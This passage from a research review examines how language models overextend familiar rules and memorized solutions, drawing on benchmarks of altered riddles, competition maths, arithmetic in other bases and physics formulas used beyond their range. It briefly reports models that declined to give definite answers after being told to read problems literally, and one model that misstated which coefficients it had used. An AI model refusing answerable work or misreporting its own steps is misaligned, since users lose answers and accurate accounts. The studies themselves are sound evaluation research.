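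The pass rates are harder to interpret. None of the three worlds follows ordinary physics, so there is no baseline for calculating an accuracy gap. An attempt also passes only if everything in it is correct, which makes the totals look worse than the individual answers. In Decay World, 62% of the numerical predictions were right, but at that rate an attempt's four predictions would all be right only about one time in seven if they were independent. In the F = mv world, GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five attempts but failed three because its rules were repetitive or badly organized. Without the criterion for how the rules were written, 9 of the 15 attempts would have passed.

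Errors also carry over from one stage to the next, because the model makes its predictions from its own rules. In Decay World, only three attempts reached the prediction stage with both earlier stages correct, and all three then failed. Faulty rules therefore cannot explain every wrong prediction, but three attempts are too few to show how often predictions fail when the earlier stages are correct.

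The ban on vocabulary is also stricter than a test of overextension needs to be. In one attempt in Aristotle's world, Claude wrote that it would not import the standard answer that a feather falls just like an iron ball. Zhang counts this as a leak of modern physics because the ban covers naming an idea even to reject it. But it could equally be evidence that the model had recognized the familiar rule and was trying to set it aside.

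### Rules for invented languages

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) draw a more favourable conclusion from unfamiliar rules. Their paper, *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, disputes the view that language models only recombine surface patterns, such as which words tend to follow which. They described the rules of invented languages in plain English and gave no examples of correct output. Text that follows these rules is very unlikely by the standards of ordinary language. They ran each set of instructions 50 times per model on GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen with and without thinking mode.

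One experiment separates using a pattern from merely having seen it. The models wrote a story under three conditions. The first prompt asked for an ordinary English story. The second asked for the same thing but also contained a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. The third presented the same list as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. These are the median shares of rare pairs in the stories, after the researchers had removed surrounding text such as explanations:

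| Model | Ordinary story | Ordinary story, list in the prompt | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen, thinking mode | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

The last two columns show that seeing the list had a small effect, but the instruction to use it had a far larger one. This suggests that the models were not simply repeating unusual letters from the prompt. Llama, which had no training in following instructions, was the exception. Its stories in the new language contained almost no rare pairs and were not reliably different from those it wrote when the list was present but it was not told to use it.

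In another experiment, the models had to add an irrelevant verb to each main verb and mark it with the ending -qw. This went against the tendency of neighbouring words to be related in meaning. When a second version of the prompt specified that the added verb should be unrelated in meaning and feel random, the paired verbs became less similar for every model. The models also marked fewer verbs correctly, possibly because of the extra demand.

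The hardest tasks were translations between invented languages, with about 15 to 17 rules at once. In one task, -qw marks the past tense in the first language and the future tense in the second, so a model that copies the ending changes the meaning. All the models came closer to the correct translation than random strings did, but this is easy to do because the prompt and the answer share some letters.

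A stricter version uses mainly numbers and punctuation, and the correct answer contains none of the prompt's characters. Qwen in thinking mode had a median similarity of 0.65 to the correct answer, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o was next at 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored zero. Qwen occasionally produced an exact translation. To check whether the models could have memorized the answers, the researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from the prompts and answers. They found only one of the strings, in unrelated contexts.

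Zimmerman and colleagues claim only to have shown that models can follow such rules, and a few exact translations under so many constraints are strong evidence for that claim. Their results on reliability resemble those of Wu and colleagues, with performance falling sharply as the required text became less familiar. The two studies therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, since both find that models can depart from a familiar pattern when told to, but that the pattern still influences their answers.

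### Does a drop in accuracy show recitation?

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) defines a large drop in accuracy under rules that contradict known facts as confirmation that a model recites memorized knowledge instead of reasoning from the new premise. The paper examines models trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards for good answers shape a model's behaviour. Under such rules, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 64.2% to 36.0% for a smaller one.

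Recitation would produce a drop of this size, but so would difficulty carrying out the new rule. On the shuffled-alphabet puzzles, for example, GPT-4's scores rose to a human level once it could use code to find the positions of letters. The study's analysis of the models' written reasoning is more relevant than the drop because it can show them using the old fact. Wrong answers can also show this, as in Decay World.

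"Recitation" can also mean two different things. A model might have memorized the answers to individual problems, or it might have learned a general procedure that works only under the usual conditions. GPT-4's scores on longer sums help to distinguish them:

| Digits in each number | Base 10 | Base 9 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 74.0% |
| 3 | 87.1% | 32.2% | 33.2% |
| 4 | 83.4% | 14.6% | 9.1% |

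Accuracy falls more slowly in base 10 as the numbers get longer. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign of memorization, since extra digits would matter little to a model that recalls the answer. Memorization is plausible for two-digit sums, because there are only 8,100 of them. But there are 81 million sums of two four-digit numbers, far too many for memorized answers to explain GPT-4's score of 83.4%. GPT-4 must have had some procedure for base 10 that it could not apply as well in other bases.

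The steeper decline in base 9 can also be explained without memorization. If a model got each column right 62% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve 38% of two-digit sums, 24% of three-digit sums and 15% of four-digit sums. GPT-4's scores are close to these figures at two and four digits and somewhat higher at three. In base 16, however, GPT-4's score of 74% on two-digit sums would imply about 55% on four-digit sums under the same assumption, but it scored only 9.1%. It may have memorized many short sums in base 16, which are common in computing, without learning a reliable method for longer ones.

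### Unfamiliarity and practice

People also make more mistakes under rules they have rarely used. Someone who adds quickly in base 10 would probably be slow and error-prone in base 9, yet no one would conclude that they had only memorized sums. The objection is that a drop in accuracy therefore does not show recitation in models either.

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) gave people and models matched versions of the Wason task, which asks what to check to find out whether an if–then rule holds. Some rules were realistic, such as that people engaged to be married must be adults, and others were arbitrary. Both people and models tended to reason better with the realistic rules, although the logic was the same.

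Webb and colleagues tested people on the shuffled-alphabet puzzles. If the shuffled alphabet begins x, y, l, k, w, b, the easier puzzles change k to w, the next letter, and the harder ones change k to b, two places along. The 97 people who did the harder puzzles scored lower than the 99 who did the easier ones, and GPT-4 also scored lower on the harder puzzles. Similar shares of errors followed a different but defensible rule, 46% for GPT-4 and 39% for people in an earlier study.

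People still did better than GPT-4 when it could not run code. Because everyone in the experiment used the shuffled alphabet, the results show that people find a longer step harder, but not how much the unfamiliar alphabet lowered their scores. Measuring that would require also giving people the same puzzles in the ordinary alphabet.

Wu and colleagues reply that people may do worse under time pressure but can apply a new rule if they have enough time to reason and revise. This is a hypothesis, since they did not test people on their tasks. They also argue that human performance is not the right standard, because a system that has truly learned addition should be able to use it in any base. This second reply addresses a different question from the objection. Comparing models with people is relevant to whether a drop in performance rules out reasoning, but it doesn't matter to a user who only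 needs a correct sum in base 9.

Practice is easier to test in models than in people, because a researcher can add worked examples to the prompt. Wu and colleagues did this for two-digit addition with GPT-4:

| Worked examples | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| 1 | 97.3% | 48.1% | 99.7% | 25.7% | 49.1% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 79.7% | 99.9% | 68.4% | 70.6% |
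| 16 | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

Sixteen examples shrank the gap between base 10 and base 9 from about 60 points to 11.5. In base 8, a single example nearly closed the gap with base 10, which suggests that GPT-4 already had most of the ability it needed. Performance in bases 11 and 16 fell at first, perhaps because they use letters as digits. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remains and that the gains level off, so more examples would probably not close it. That is reasonable for base 9, where going from 8 to 16 examples added only 2.6 points, but less convincing for base 11, where it added 7.3.

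The size of the gap also depends on the prompt. When the prompt contained no examples, asking GPT-4 to think step by step lowered its base 8 score from 82.3% to 60.2%. The gap between base 10 and base 8 was 18, 38 or 2 points, depending on the wording and on whether the prompt included one example. A single measurement of this kind therefore reflects the prompt as much as what the model has learned.

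Thinking mode gives a model something like the extra time that Wu and colleagues believe people need. Zimmerman and colleagues ran Qwen on the strict translation task with the mode on and off, using the same rules in the prompt. Its median similarity to the correct answer was 0.65 with the mode on and no higher than GPT-4o's 0.06 with it off.

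## Familiar problems changed without warning

Some tests identify the changed rule in the prompt, for example by asking the model to add in base 9. In others, the model has to notice the change unaided. A researcher takes a problem that appears in many books and websites, changes a few words so that the usual solution fails, and asks it as if it were an ordinary question.

### Riddles without a trick

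In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the last day to Monday, so there is nothing left to explain. A model that still looks for a trick is overextending a rule that works for most texts of this kind.

Another of the study's 30 pairs starts with a riddle in which six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket. The solution is that the last person took the basket with the egg in it. In the altered version, only five people take an egg. The researchers gave all 60 items to nine models, ten times each, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also tested 100 adults, who each answered three real riddles and three altered ones with no time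 limit.

| | Real riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Real riddles recited almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
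| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Average of the models | 84.9% | 50.7% | |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | |

Every model did worse on the altered riddles than on the originals, while people did much better. The models may have done better on the originals partly because they remembered famous answers, so their explanations are more informative. In 90.8% of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, the explanation relied on a trick. Across all answers to altered riddles, the models looked for a trick in 49.7% and people in 11.6%.

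The accuracy scores may understate the problem, because the old rule sometimes leads to an acceptable answer. In one real riddle, the largest of a circle, a square and a triangle is the triangle, because its name has the most letters. The altered version has a tiny triangle, a medium circle and a large rectangle, so counting letters still gives the correct answer, the rectangle. The main scoring scheme also accepts a horse called Sunday in the altered cowboy riddle, as long as the cowboy leaves on Monday.

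Fascendini and colleagues also tested memorization by giving each model the first 40% of each real riddle and asking it to complete the rest. All nine models could complete the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears", whose answer is an echo. Each standard deviation of better recall of a riddle raised a model's odds of solving it by 43% and lowered its odds of solving the altered twin by 24%. The second effect is modest, since it would reduce a 50% chance of solving an altered riddle to 43%.

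Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 recited the same share of the riddles, but their scores on the altered versions differed by 51 points, so knowing a riddle by heart does not make overextension inevitable.

The comparison with people is imperfect because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, whereas many of the riddles were probably in the models' training data. Someone who has heard the cowboy riddle many times might also answer "the horse" before noticing the word "Monday". A closer comparison would test people on altered versions of riddles they know well.

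### Competition problems that need a new method

Altered riddles are easier than the originals, but most altered mathematics problems are harder. Huang and colleagues built MATH-Perturb from 279 problems at the hardest level of the MATH competition set. Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each problem, changing as little of the text as possible. The original method still works for one version, which usually has different numbers, but not for the other. Both versions have different answers from the original, so a model that repeats a memorized answer is always wrong.

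In one of the original problems, three of ten people sitting at a round table are picked at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people from ten, and in 10 of them the three sit consecutively, so the answer is 10/120, or 1/12.

In the altered version, the three people present in a specific order. The task is now to find the probability that the first presenter sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must still be neighbours, but the second presenter must also be in the middle. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. The second presenter can be any of the ten people and the first can sit on either side, which leaves one seat for the third. That makes 20 successful choices, so the probability is 20/720, or 1/36.

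Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly wrote that all three people must sit consecutively, but then treated this as the whole condition and answered 1/12, the correct answer under the old rule. It failed 10 of 20 attempts at the problem, and Huang and colleagues attribute three of those failures to this mistake. The other seven had different causes.

These are the scores of six of the 18 models:

| Model | Original problems | Altered, same method | Altered, new method needed | Drop between altered versions |
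|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 16.5 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 12.9 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.2% | 82.8% | 67.0% | 15.8 points |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% | 15.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 22.6 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 19.7 points |

The last column is the difference of differences. It rules out sensitivity to new wording or numbers as the explanation, but not greater difficulty.

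To estimate how much of the drop comes from overextension, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each model to problems it had solved in an easier version. They traced 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorized methods or assumptions. If those samples are typical, overextension caused o1-mini to miss about 22 of the 279 problems and Claude about 29, roughly half of each model's drop. These estimates are rough because the samples are small.

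Counting only the answers that matched the original problem's answer would have missed most of these errors. Only 9 of o1-mini's 60 wrong answers matched, because applying an old method to new numbers usually gives a different wrong answer.

The researchers also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt as an example, which they warn can mislead a model. With the example, o1-mini got 24 problems wrong that it had previously solved, but it also solved 24 that it had previously got wrong, so its score stayed at 78.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 27 problems wrong that it had previously solved and solved 57 that it had previously got wrong. Some of these changes would happen without any example, since Claude solves the round-table problem in only half its attempts.

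The example did not lower overall accuracy for most models, but it helped some of them far more on problems where the old method still worked. Claude's score rose by 25 points on those problems and by 11 on problems where the method failed, so the gap between the two grew from 20 points to 34.

### Simple problems with one condition changed

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, use mostly primary-school problems to reduce the role of difficulty. Their benchmark, RoR-Bench, is in Chinese and contains 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs with images. In one pair, two cars start 300 km apart and drive toward each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after 300/130, or about 2.3, hours. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other and never meet.

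Accuracy on the text problems fell by an average of 52 points. OpenAI's o1 went from 86% to 30% and DeepSeek-R1 from 86% to 23%. Many of the image pairs use famous optical illusions, and GPT-4.5's accuracy on these pairs fell from 91% to 18%. The OpenAI models often named the illusion an image came from, which helped them on the original question but hurt them on the altered one.

About a fifth of the altered text problems have no solution, so they test something somewhat different. Leaving them out would change the result only a little, raising o1's score on the altered problems from 30% to 34% and DeepSeek-R1's from 23% to 28%.

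*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents ReasoningTrap, a benchmark of 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles. For the mathematics problems, a language model proposed five new conditions for each of 220 competition problems. Another model and then a human expert rejected any version that was contradictory or unsolvable, or that had the same answer as the original. This left 84 of the 1,100 proposals.

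The puzzles cover ten familiar types, and the changes usually make them trivial. For example, Fibonacci's puzzle is to work out how a population of rabbits grows when each pair keeps producing new pairs. In the altered version, the first pair is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. One model changed "permanently" to "temporarily" in its reasoning and produced the familiar sequence.

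The gaps were also large on mathematics problems. Qwen3-32B in thinking mode solved 73% of the original problems from the AIME contest and 30% of the altered versions. On problems from MATH, it solved 86% of the originals and 31% of the altered versions.

### How much is ordinary unreliability?

Neither RoR-Bench nor ReasoningTrap includes altered problems that the old method still solves. The omission matters especially for RoR-Bench, because Yan and colleagues chose originals that leading models could already solve. If a model's accuracy varies from one wording to the next, its accuracy on problems selected for high scores will tend to fall after any change.

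*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this variation can be. Its basic problem gives the number of brothers and sisters Alice has and asks how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. Changing the numbers doesn't change the method or the difficulty, yet GPT-4 was right nearly every time with one pair of numbers and almost never with another. The researchers ran each version 60 times, so chance cannot explain the difference.

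They also checked that the models could handle the individual steps. When the question was how many girls there are in total, which requires the same sum, the large swings mostly disappeared.

A model this unstable could solve the original problem and fail the altered one even if the alteration left the method valid. In MATH-Perturb, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 6 points lower on the variants that keep the method valid, and o1-mini's score did not fall, so instability explains little of the drop on the variants that break the method.

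Leakage of test problems into training data can also hide the instability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the Alice problem became public, solved nearly all versions of it but did badly on a closely related problem that was not yet public. Nezhurina and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem, and it showed the same pattern.

Ordinary unreliability is much lower in the best models of late 2026, but it has not disappeared. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study from November, tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts in groups of four close variants. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but on average they got all four variants right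 in 85.8% of groups.

Much of that fall comes from requiring four correct answers instead of one. A model that gets 97% of prompts right and makes its mistakes independently would answer all four correctly about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The lower figure is still the relevant one for someone who needs the model to succeed on every variant.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it during development, so the exam probably overstates how often leading models fail at elementary tasks. Even on these prompts, the single-prompt error rate was 2% to 4%, so a loss of 20 or 30 points on altered text problems would be hard to attribute to ordinary unreliability in a model of this class.

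### The misprint objection

A wrong answer to an altered problem may be a sensible guess about what the user meant. Few people ask when two cars driving apart will meet, so a model might answer as if the writer meant "toward each other". Suppose 1 in 1,000 people who send this kind of problem want the altered version, while 1 in 500 of the rest produce the same text by mistake. About two-thirds of the altered texts would then be misprints, so the user would usually want the answer to the standard problem.

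Some models detect a change to a familiar problem but dismiss it as a mistake, which Jang and colleagues call "input distrust." In one of their examples, the prompt explicitly states that a puzzle is not the Tower of Hanoi, a famous puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model treated the statement as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi, which is a different failure from not detecting the change.

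The most direct way to test the objection is to rule out misprints in the prompt. Yan and colleagues added a guarantee that the problems were correct and told the models to follow their literal meaning. They did so for both the original and the altered problems:

| Model | Original | Altered | Original with guarantee | Altered with guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86% | 30% | 86% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86% | 23% | 86% | 26% |
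| GPT-4.5 | 81% | 27% | 79% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 82% | 21% | 44% | 32% |

Across all the models, the guarantee raised average accuracy on altered problems by 5 points and lowered it on the originals by 3, shrinking the average gap from 52 points to 44. Most of the gap remained, so misprints explain at most part of it, unless the models disregarded the guarantee.

The results for Gemini 2.0 Pro show why the original problems should be tested with the guarantee too. Its gap shrank from 61 points to 13, mainly because it began to fail the originals. Yan and colleagues found that models given the guarantee often became too strict about wording. For example, when asked whether a game was fair, they questioned the definition of fairness and declined to give a definite answer. Testing only the altered problems would have hidden this over-restriction.

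In ReasoningTrap, hints of this kind raised Qwen3-32B's score on the altered AIME problems from 30% to 36–43%, still far below its 73% on the originals. On the altered MATH problems, the hints added 1 to 10 points.

Telling the model to read a problem literally can also warn it that something about the problem is unusual. Test designers can avoid this by making changes that no one would make by accident. Nobody would add a whole clause about the order of presenters by mistake, though they might change the one word that sets the direction of the cars. Test designers can also give credit for an answer that covers both readings, such as "They never meet, but if you meant toward each other, it takes about 2.3 hours."

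The objection applies to the altered riddles as well. "How is this possible?" is an odd question to ask about a cowboy who arrives on Sunday and leaves on Monday, so a reader might suspect a mistake. Fascendini and colleagues consider a related defence of the models, that it is statistically reasonable to expect a trick because texts that look like riddles nearly always contain one. They reply that the models still fail to check whether this particular text needs a trick. People usually took the altered riddles at face value and got 80.5% of them right, which supports this reply.

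### Thinking mode and newer models

More reasoning might be expected to help a model notice a changed condition. In 2025, it often did the opposite. ReasoningTrap gives the cleanest comparison because it includes four models that can run with thinking mode on or off. In both settings, the prompt asked them to reason step by step. The mathematics scores here are averages over all 84 altered problems:

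| Model | Mathematics, thinking off | Mathematics, thinking on | Puzzles, thinking off | Puzzles, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 46% | 30% | 68% | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49% | 22% | 65% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% | 47% | 66% | 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42% | 38% | 73% | 53% |

Thinking mode did not improve any of these scores. It lowered them severely for both Qwen models, but the drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash was within the margin of error. The harm therefore depends on the model's training and is not an inevitable effect of longer reasoning.

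To see where the reasoning went wrong, Jang and colleagues split each response into paragraphs. They converted each paragraph into a list of numbers representing its content and checked whether it was more similar to the solution of the original problem or to that of the altered one. They called the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution the "contamination ratio". Accuracy changed little when this ratio was below about 40% but fell sharply above that. In the more advanced reasoning models, contamination tended to grow as the response went on.

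They also forced Qwen3-32B to stop reasoning after 2,000 tokens and answer. Its accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 30% to 51%, but its accuracy on the originals fell from 73% to 29%. Limiting the reasoning is therefore a poor solution for users who don't know which kind of problem they have. The result is also consistent with the idea that the model's longer reasoning led it back to the familiar problem. But many of the altered problems need only a short solution, so a limit hurts accuracy on them less.

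Other tests from the same period are more favourable to reasoning models. On RoR-Bench, thinking mode made little difference to the altered problems. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 24% with it and 21% without it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% with it and 27% without it. On MATH-Perturb, o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved about twice as many as GPT-4o of the problems altered so that the original method fails, and their accuracy fell less. Long reasoning helps with harder mathematics even when a model must also notice a change, whereas the altered puzzles in ReasoningTrap need very little reasoning once the model accepts the new condition.

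Reasoning models also did better on variants of the Alice problem, although Nezhurina and colleagues still found large swings in the performance of DeepSeek-R1 and several others. The swings were small for o1-preview and o3-mini, but the researchers could not rule out that those models had seen similar problems in training.

Newer models did not always do better on the altered riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86%, above the human average and up from 47% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower than the older GPT-4.1, and Claude Opus 4.6 came last, well behind the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the nine models used thinking mode, but they explicitly switched it off only for Qwen3.5 and left the others on their default settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result shows that a model from early 2026 could handle most of these riddles. The low scores of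 other models from that time may be a poor guide to how they would do with time to reason.

By November 2026, the leading models' mistakes on elementary tasks mostly involved images. Kelly and colleagues classify 73% of the wrong answers in their exam as failures of visual perception. Extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text and symbols, presumably because a model that has misread a picture reasons from the wrong facts. The exam does not pair its prompts with famous originals, so it does not measure how often the newest models still fall back on a familiar solution. But the results show that these models have the basic skills needed to solve an altered riddle, so difficulty is a less likely explanation when they get one wrong.

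## Scientific formulas outside their range of validity

Most formulas that scientists use are approximations. For small swings of a pendulum, a physicist replaces the sine of the angle with the angle itself, which simplifies the equations with almost no loss of accuracy. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2026) say in *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* that physics requires skills beyond mathematics, including judging when such a step is justified. They warn that language models may use a standard approximation without checking that its conditions hold, but their position paper does not measure how often this happens.

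One example is perturbation theory, which estimates the energies of a complicated quantum system by starting from a simpler one and adding corrections. For a system with two energy levels, 0 and D, and a disturbance that couples them with strength v, the exact lower energy is D/2 − √(D²/4 + v²), and the leading correction gives −v²/D. If v is a tenth of D, the exact and approximate values are −0.0099D and −0.0100D. If v equals D, they are −0.62D and −1.00D. The approximation requires v to be much smaller than D, but a reader cannot tell from the formula alone when this condition has failed.

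A physics experiment by Ran and colleagues, published in November 2026, is the most direct test of whether models notice when a formula no longer applies. Many of the models tested often missed this. But with thinking mode on, two frontier models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.5, solved 97% and 99% of 46 textbook problems altered so that the standard method fails. The errors described below therefore come mostly from smaller models and from frontier models answering without extended reasoning.

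### Seventy-two mechanisms in four versions

The test covers 72 physical mechanisms from atmospheric science and neighbouring fields. Each has a standard formula, a condition under which the formula fails, and a replacement.

One mechanism is melting snow. The standard formula divides the heat that reaches the snow by the heat needed to melt it, about 334 kJ per kilogram. It works if the snow is at 0 °C, but colder snow has to warm up before any of it melts. In one problem outside this range, the formula gives 38.9 mm of meltwater, but the correct answer is 28.2 mm because about 3.6 of the 13 megajoules that reach each square metre go into warming the snow.

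Another mechanism is the settling of fine particles in air. Stokes's law treats air as a continuous fluid that drags on a falling particle. But a particle about as small as the distance an air molecule travels between collisions encounters separate molecules, so it meets less drag and falls faster than the law predicts. The Cunningham slip correction accounts for this, and in one problem it raises the calculated speed from 4.16 to 7.16 micrometres per second. Stokes's law fails gradually as particles shrink, whereas the snow formula has a sharp limit at 0 °C.

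Each mechanism has four versions: one inside the standard formula's range of validity, one outside it, one outside it that states the correct formula, and one outside it that warns that the standard formula does not hold. With 20 sets of numbers for each pair of formulas, this makes 5,760 problems. In every accepted pair, the two formulas agree inside the range and differ outside it, all versions contain the quantities that the replacement formula needs, and neither the plain outside version nor the warning version names that formula. The model answers with a short program and gets up to five attempts if the program crashes.

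Ran and colleagues also pre-registered the study by writing down their criteria before each experiment. They report all the criteria, including those the results failed to meet.

### Accuracy beyond the limit

The test covered nine openly available models, seven of them both with and without thinking mode, for a total of 16 configurations. Across these configurations, accuracy was 13 to 57 percentage points lower outside a formula's range of validity than inside it. Accuracy fell by 28 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash without thinking mode, and by 12 to 32 points for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and MiniMax-M3.

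Many of the errors were overextensions of the old rule. In the open configurations, 32% to 69% of the wrong answers outside the rule's range were within 2% of the answer the rule would give. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the share was 46%.

Such errors can be large. Ran and colleagues applied the original method to 280 altered textbook problems. Its answers were off by a median of 55%, and by more than a factor of ten in 19 problems. These figures assume a solver who always uses the original method, and the researchers designed the problems so that this method would give a wrong answer.

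Some mechanisms were hard for nearly every model. On seven of them, every open configuration that could solve the version inside the formula's range of validity failed the version outside it. These seven include the exponential rise of saturation vapour pressure with temperature and the square-root dependence of methane's warming effect on its concentration. The mechanism a problem used accounted for 44% of the variation in accuracy outside the range.

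When the problem stated the correct formula, outside accuracy came within 14 points of inside accuracy in every configuration, so the models could usually apply the formula once they had it. The warning recovered only 0.7 to 8.4 points, which suggests that the models mostly had trouble producing the right formula rather than realizing they needed one.

The large recovery in the main experiment does not show that the models merely lacked knowledge, because a sentence that states the correct formula both supplies it and identifies it as the one to use. A further experiment on 17 mechanisms separated these two effects. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 23% of the outside problems without help, 54% with a handbook of 60 formulas that included the right one, and 97% with only the right formula. Access to the formula thus raised accuracy by 31 percentage points, and singling it out added another 43.

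To control for sensitivity to any change, the researchers also compared textbook problems altered so that the standard method no longer worked with ones where a geometrical detail changed but the method stayed valid. On a set of 54 problems where the method no longer worked, scores fell 12.7 points more than when only a detail changed, with a 95% interval from 4 to 21 points. This is evidence that models do worse when a method stops being valid, but the gap is much smaller than most of those on the 72 mechanisms, which lean toward uncommon formulas.

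The pre-registered criterion for a single configuration required a gap of at least 20 points on the mechanisms and at least 15 points on an earlier, smaller set of textbook problems. Fifteen of the 16 configurations met the first part, but only Qwen3-8B in thinking mode met both.

### What thinking mode changes

Ran and colleagues conclude that thinking mode does not consistently shrink the accuracy gap in open models. Their results on the altered textbook problems, which they call traps, show that it still helped:

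| Model | Gap on the mechanisms, thinking off | Gap, thinking on | Traps solved, thinking off | Traps solved, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 28 points | 13 points | 71% | 94% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 29 points | 22 points | 67% | 74% |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 40 points | 35 points | 18% | 54% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 57 points | 54 points | 22% | 25% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 30 points | 32 points | 12% | 43% |
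| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 points | 41 points | 42% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31 points | 53 points | 9% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28 points | not tested | 57% | 97% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12 points | not tested | 78% | 99% |

Every model solved more traps with thinking on, but the gap between scores on the unaltered problems and the traps can still widen if thinking helps more with the unaltered problems. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 9% to 29% on the traps and from 27% to 54% on the unaltered problems, so its gap grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. The gap is a useful measure of what goes wrong at a formula's limit, but the rise in the trap score matters more to someone who needs correct answers beyond that limit.

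Thinking mode eliminated the deficit for the two frontier models. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 97% of the traps and 91% of the unaltered problems, and GPT-5.5 solved 99% and 93%. Neither model was tested on the 72 mechanisms with thinking on. The results might well be similar, since without thinking both models did better on the outside versions of the mechanisms (67% and 87%) than on the traps (57% and 78%).

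The traps come from an earlier benchmark by largely the same team. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 436 textbook problems and altered some of them in six ways. These included pushing an approximation outside its range, changing geometric details, reversing directions, and asking for a closely related quantity. Traps that crossed a formula's limit were the hardest kind, and nine model configurations solved 42% of them overall. In the clearest case, seven of the nine gave exactly the answer that the researchers had predicted a model would get by applying the old rule.

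The August paper describes judging whether a familiar method still applies as a remaining limit for frontier models, but its figures suggest the limit is less severe than that implies. On traps whose unaltered version a model could solve, the weakest configuration failed 36% of the time and the strongest 3%, and thinking mode narrowed the gap for every model. In both studies, when a problem has no textbook answer, the benchmark relies on agreement among three leading models, followed by a human check, so it may exclude problems on which the best models disagree.

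One problem that the team left out of its statistics was still hard for the models, which together solved it in only 2 of 48 attempts. The task is to work out how pollution from a chimney spreads on a completely overcast night. On clear nights the ground cools quickly, which makes the air above it stable and slows mixing. Clouds prevent this, so the air should be classified as neutral. DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned that night means stable air and chose the wrong category. GPT-5.5, with thinking on, stated that it had used the spreading coefficients the problem required, but it had used a different set.

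### Validity judgements

When asked to judge whether the standard formula applied as well as answer each problem, DeepSeek V4 Flash rejected the formula for 32% of problems outside its range of validity and 6% of problems inside it. Ran and colleagues found that the model's wrong answers to the outside problems matched the standard formula's result about equally often whether the model had rejected the formula (53%) or accepted it (52%). In many cases, then, the model said that a formula failed but used it anyway.

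That comparison covers only wrong answers, so it leaves out any cases where rejecting the formula led the model to switch to the right one. The result shows that rejection often failed to change the calculation, but not that it always failed.

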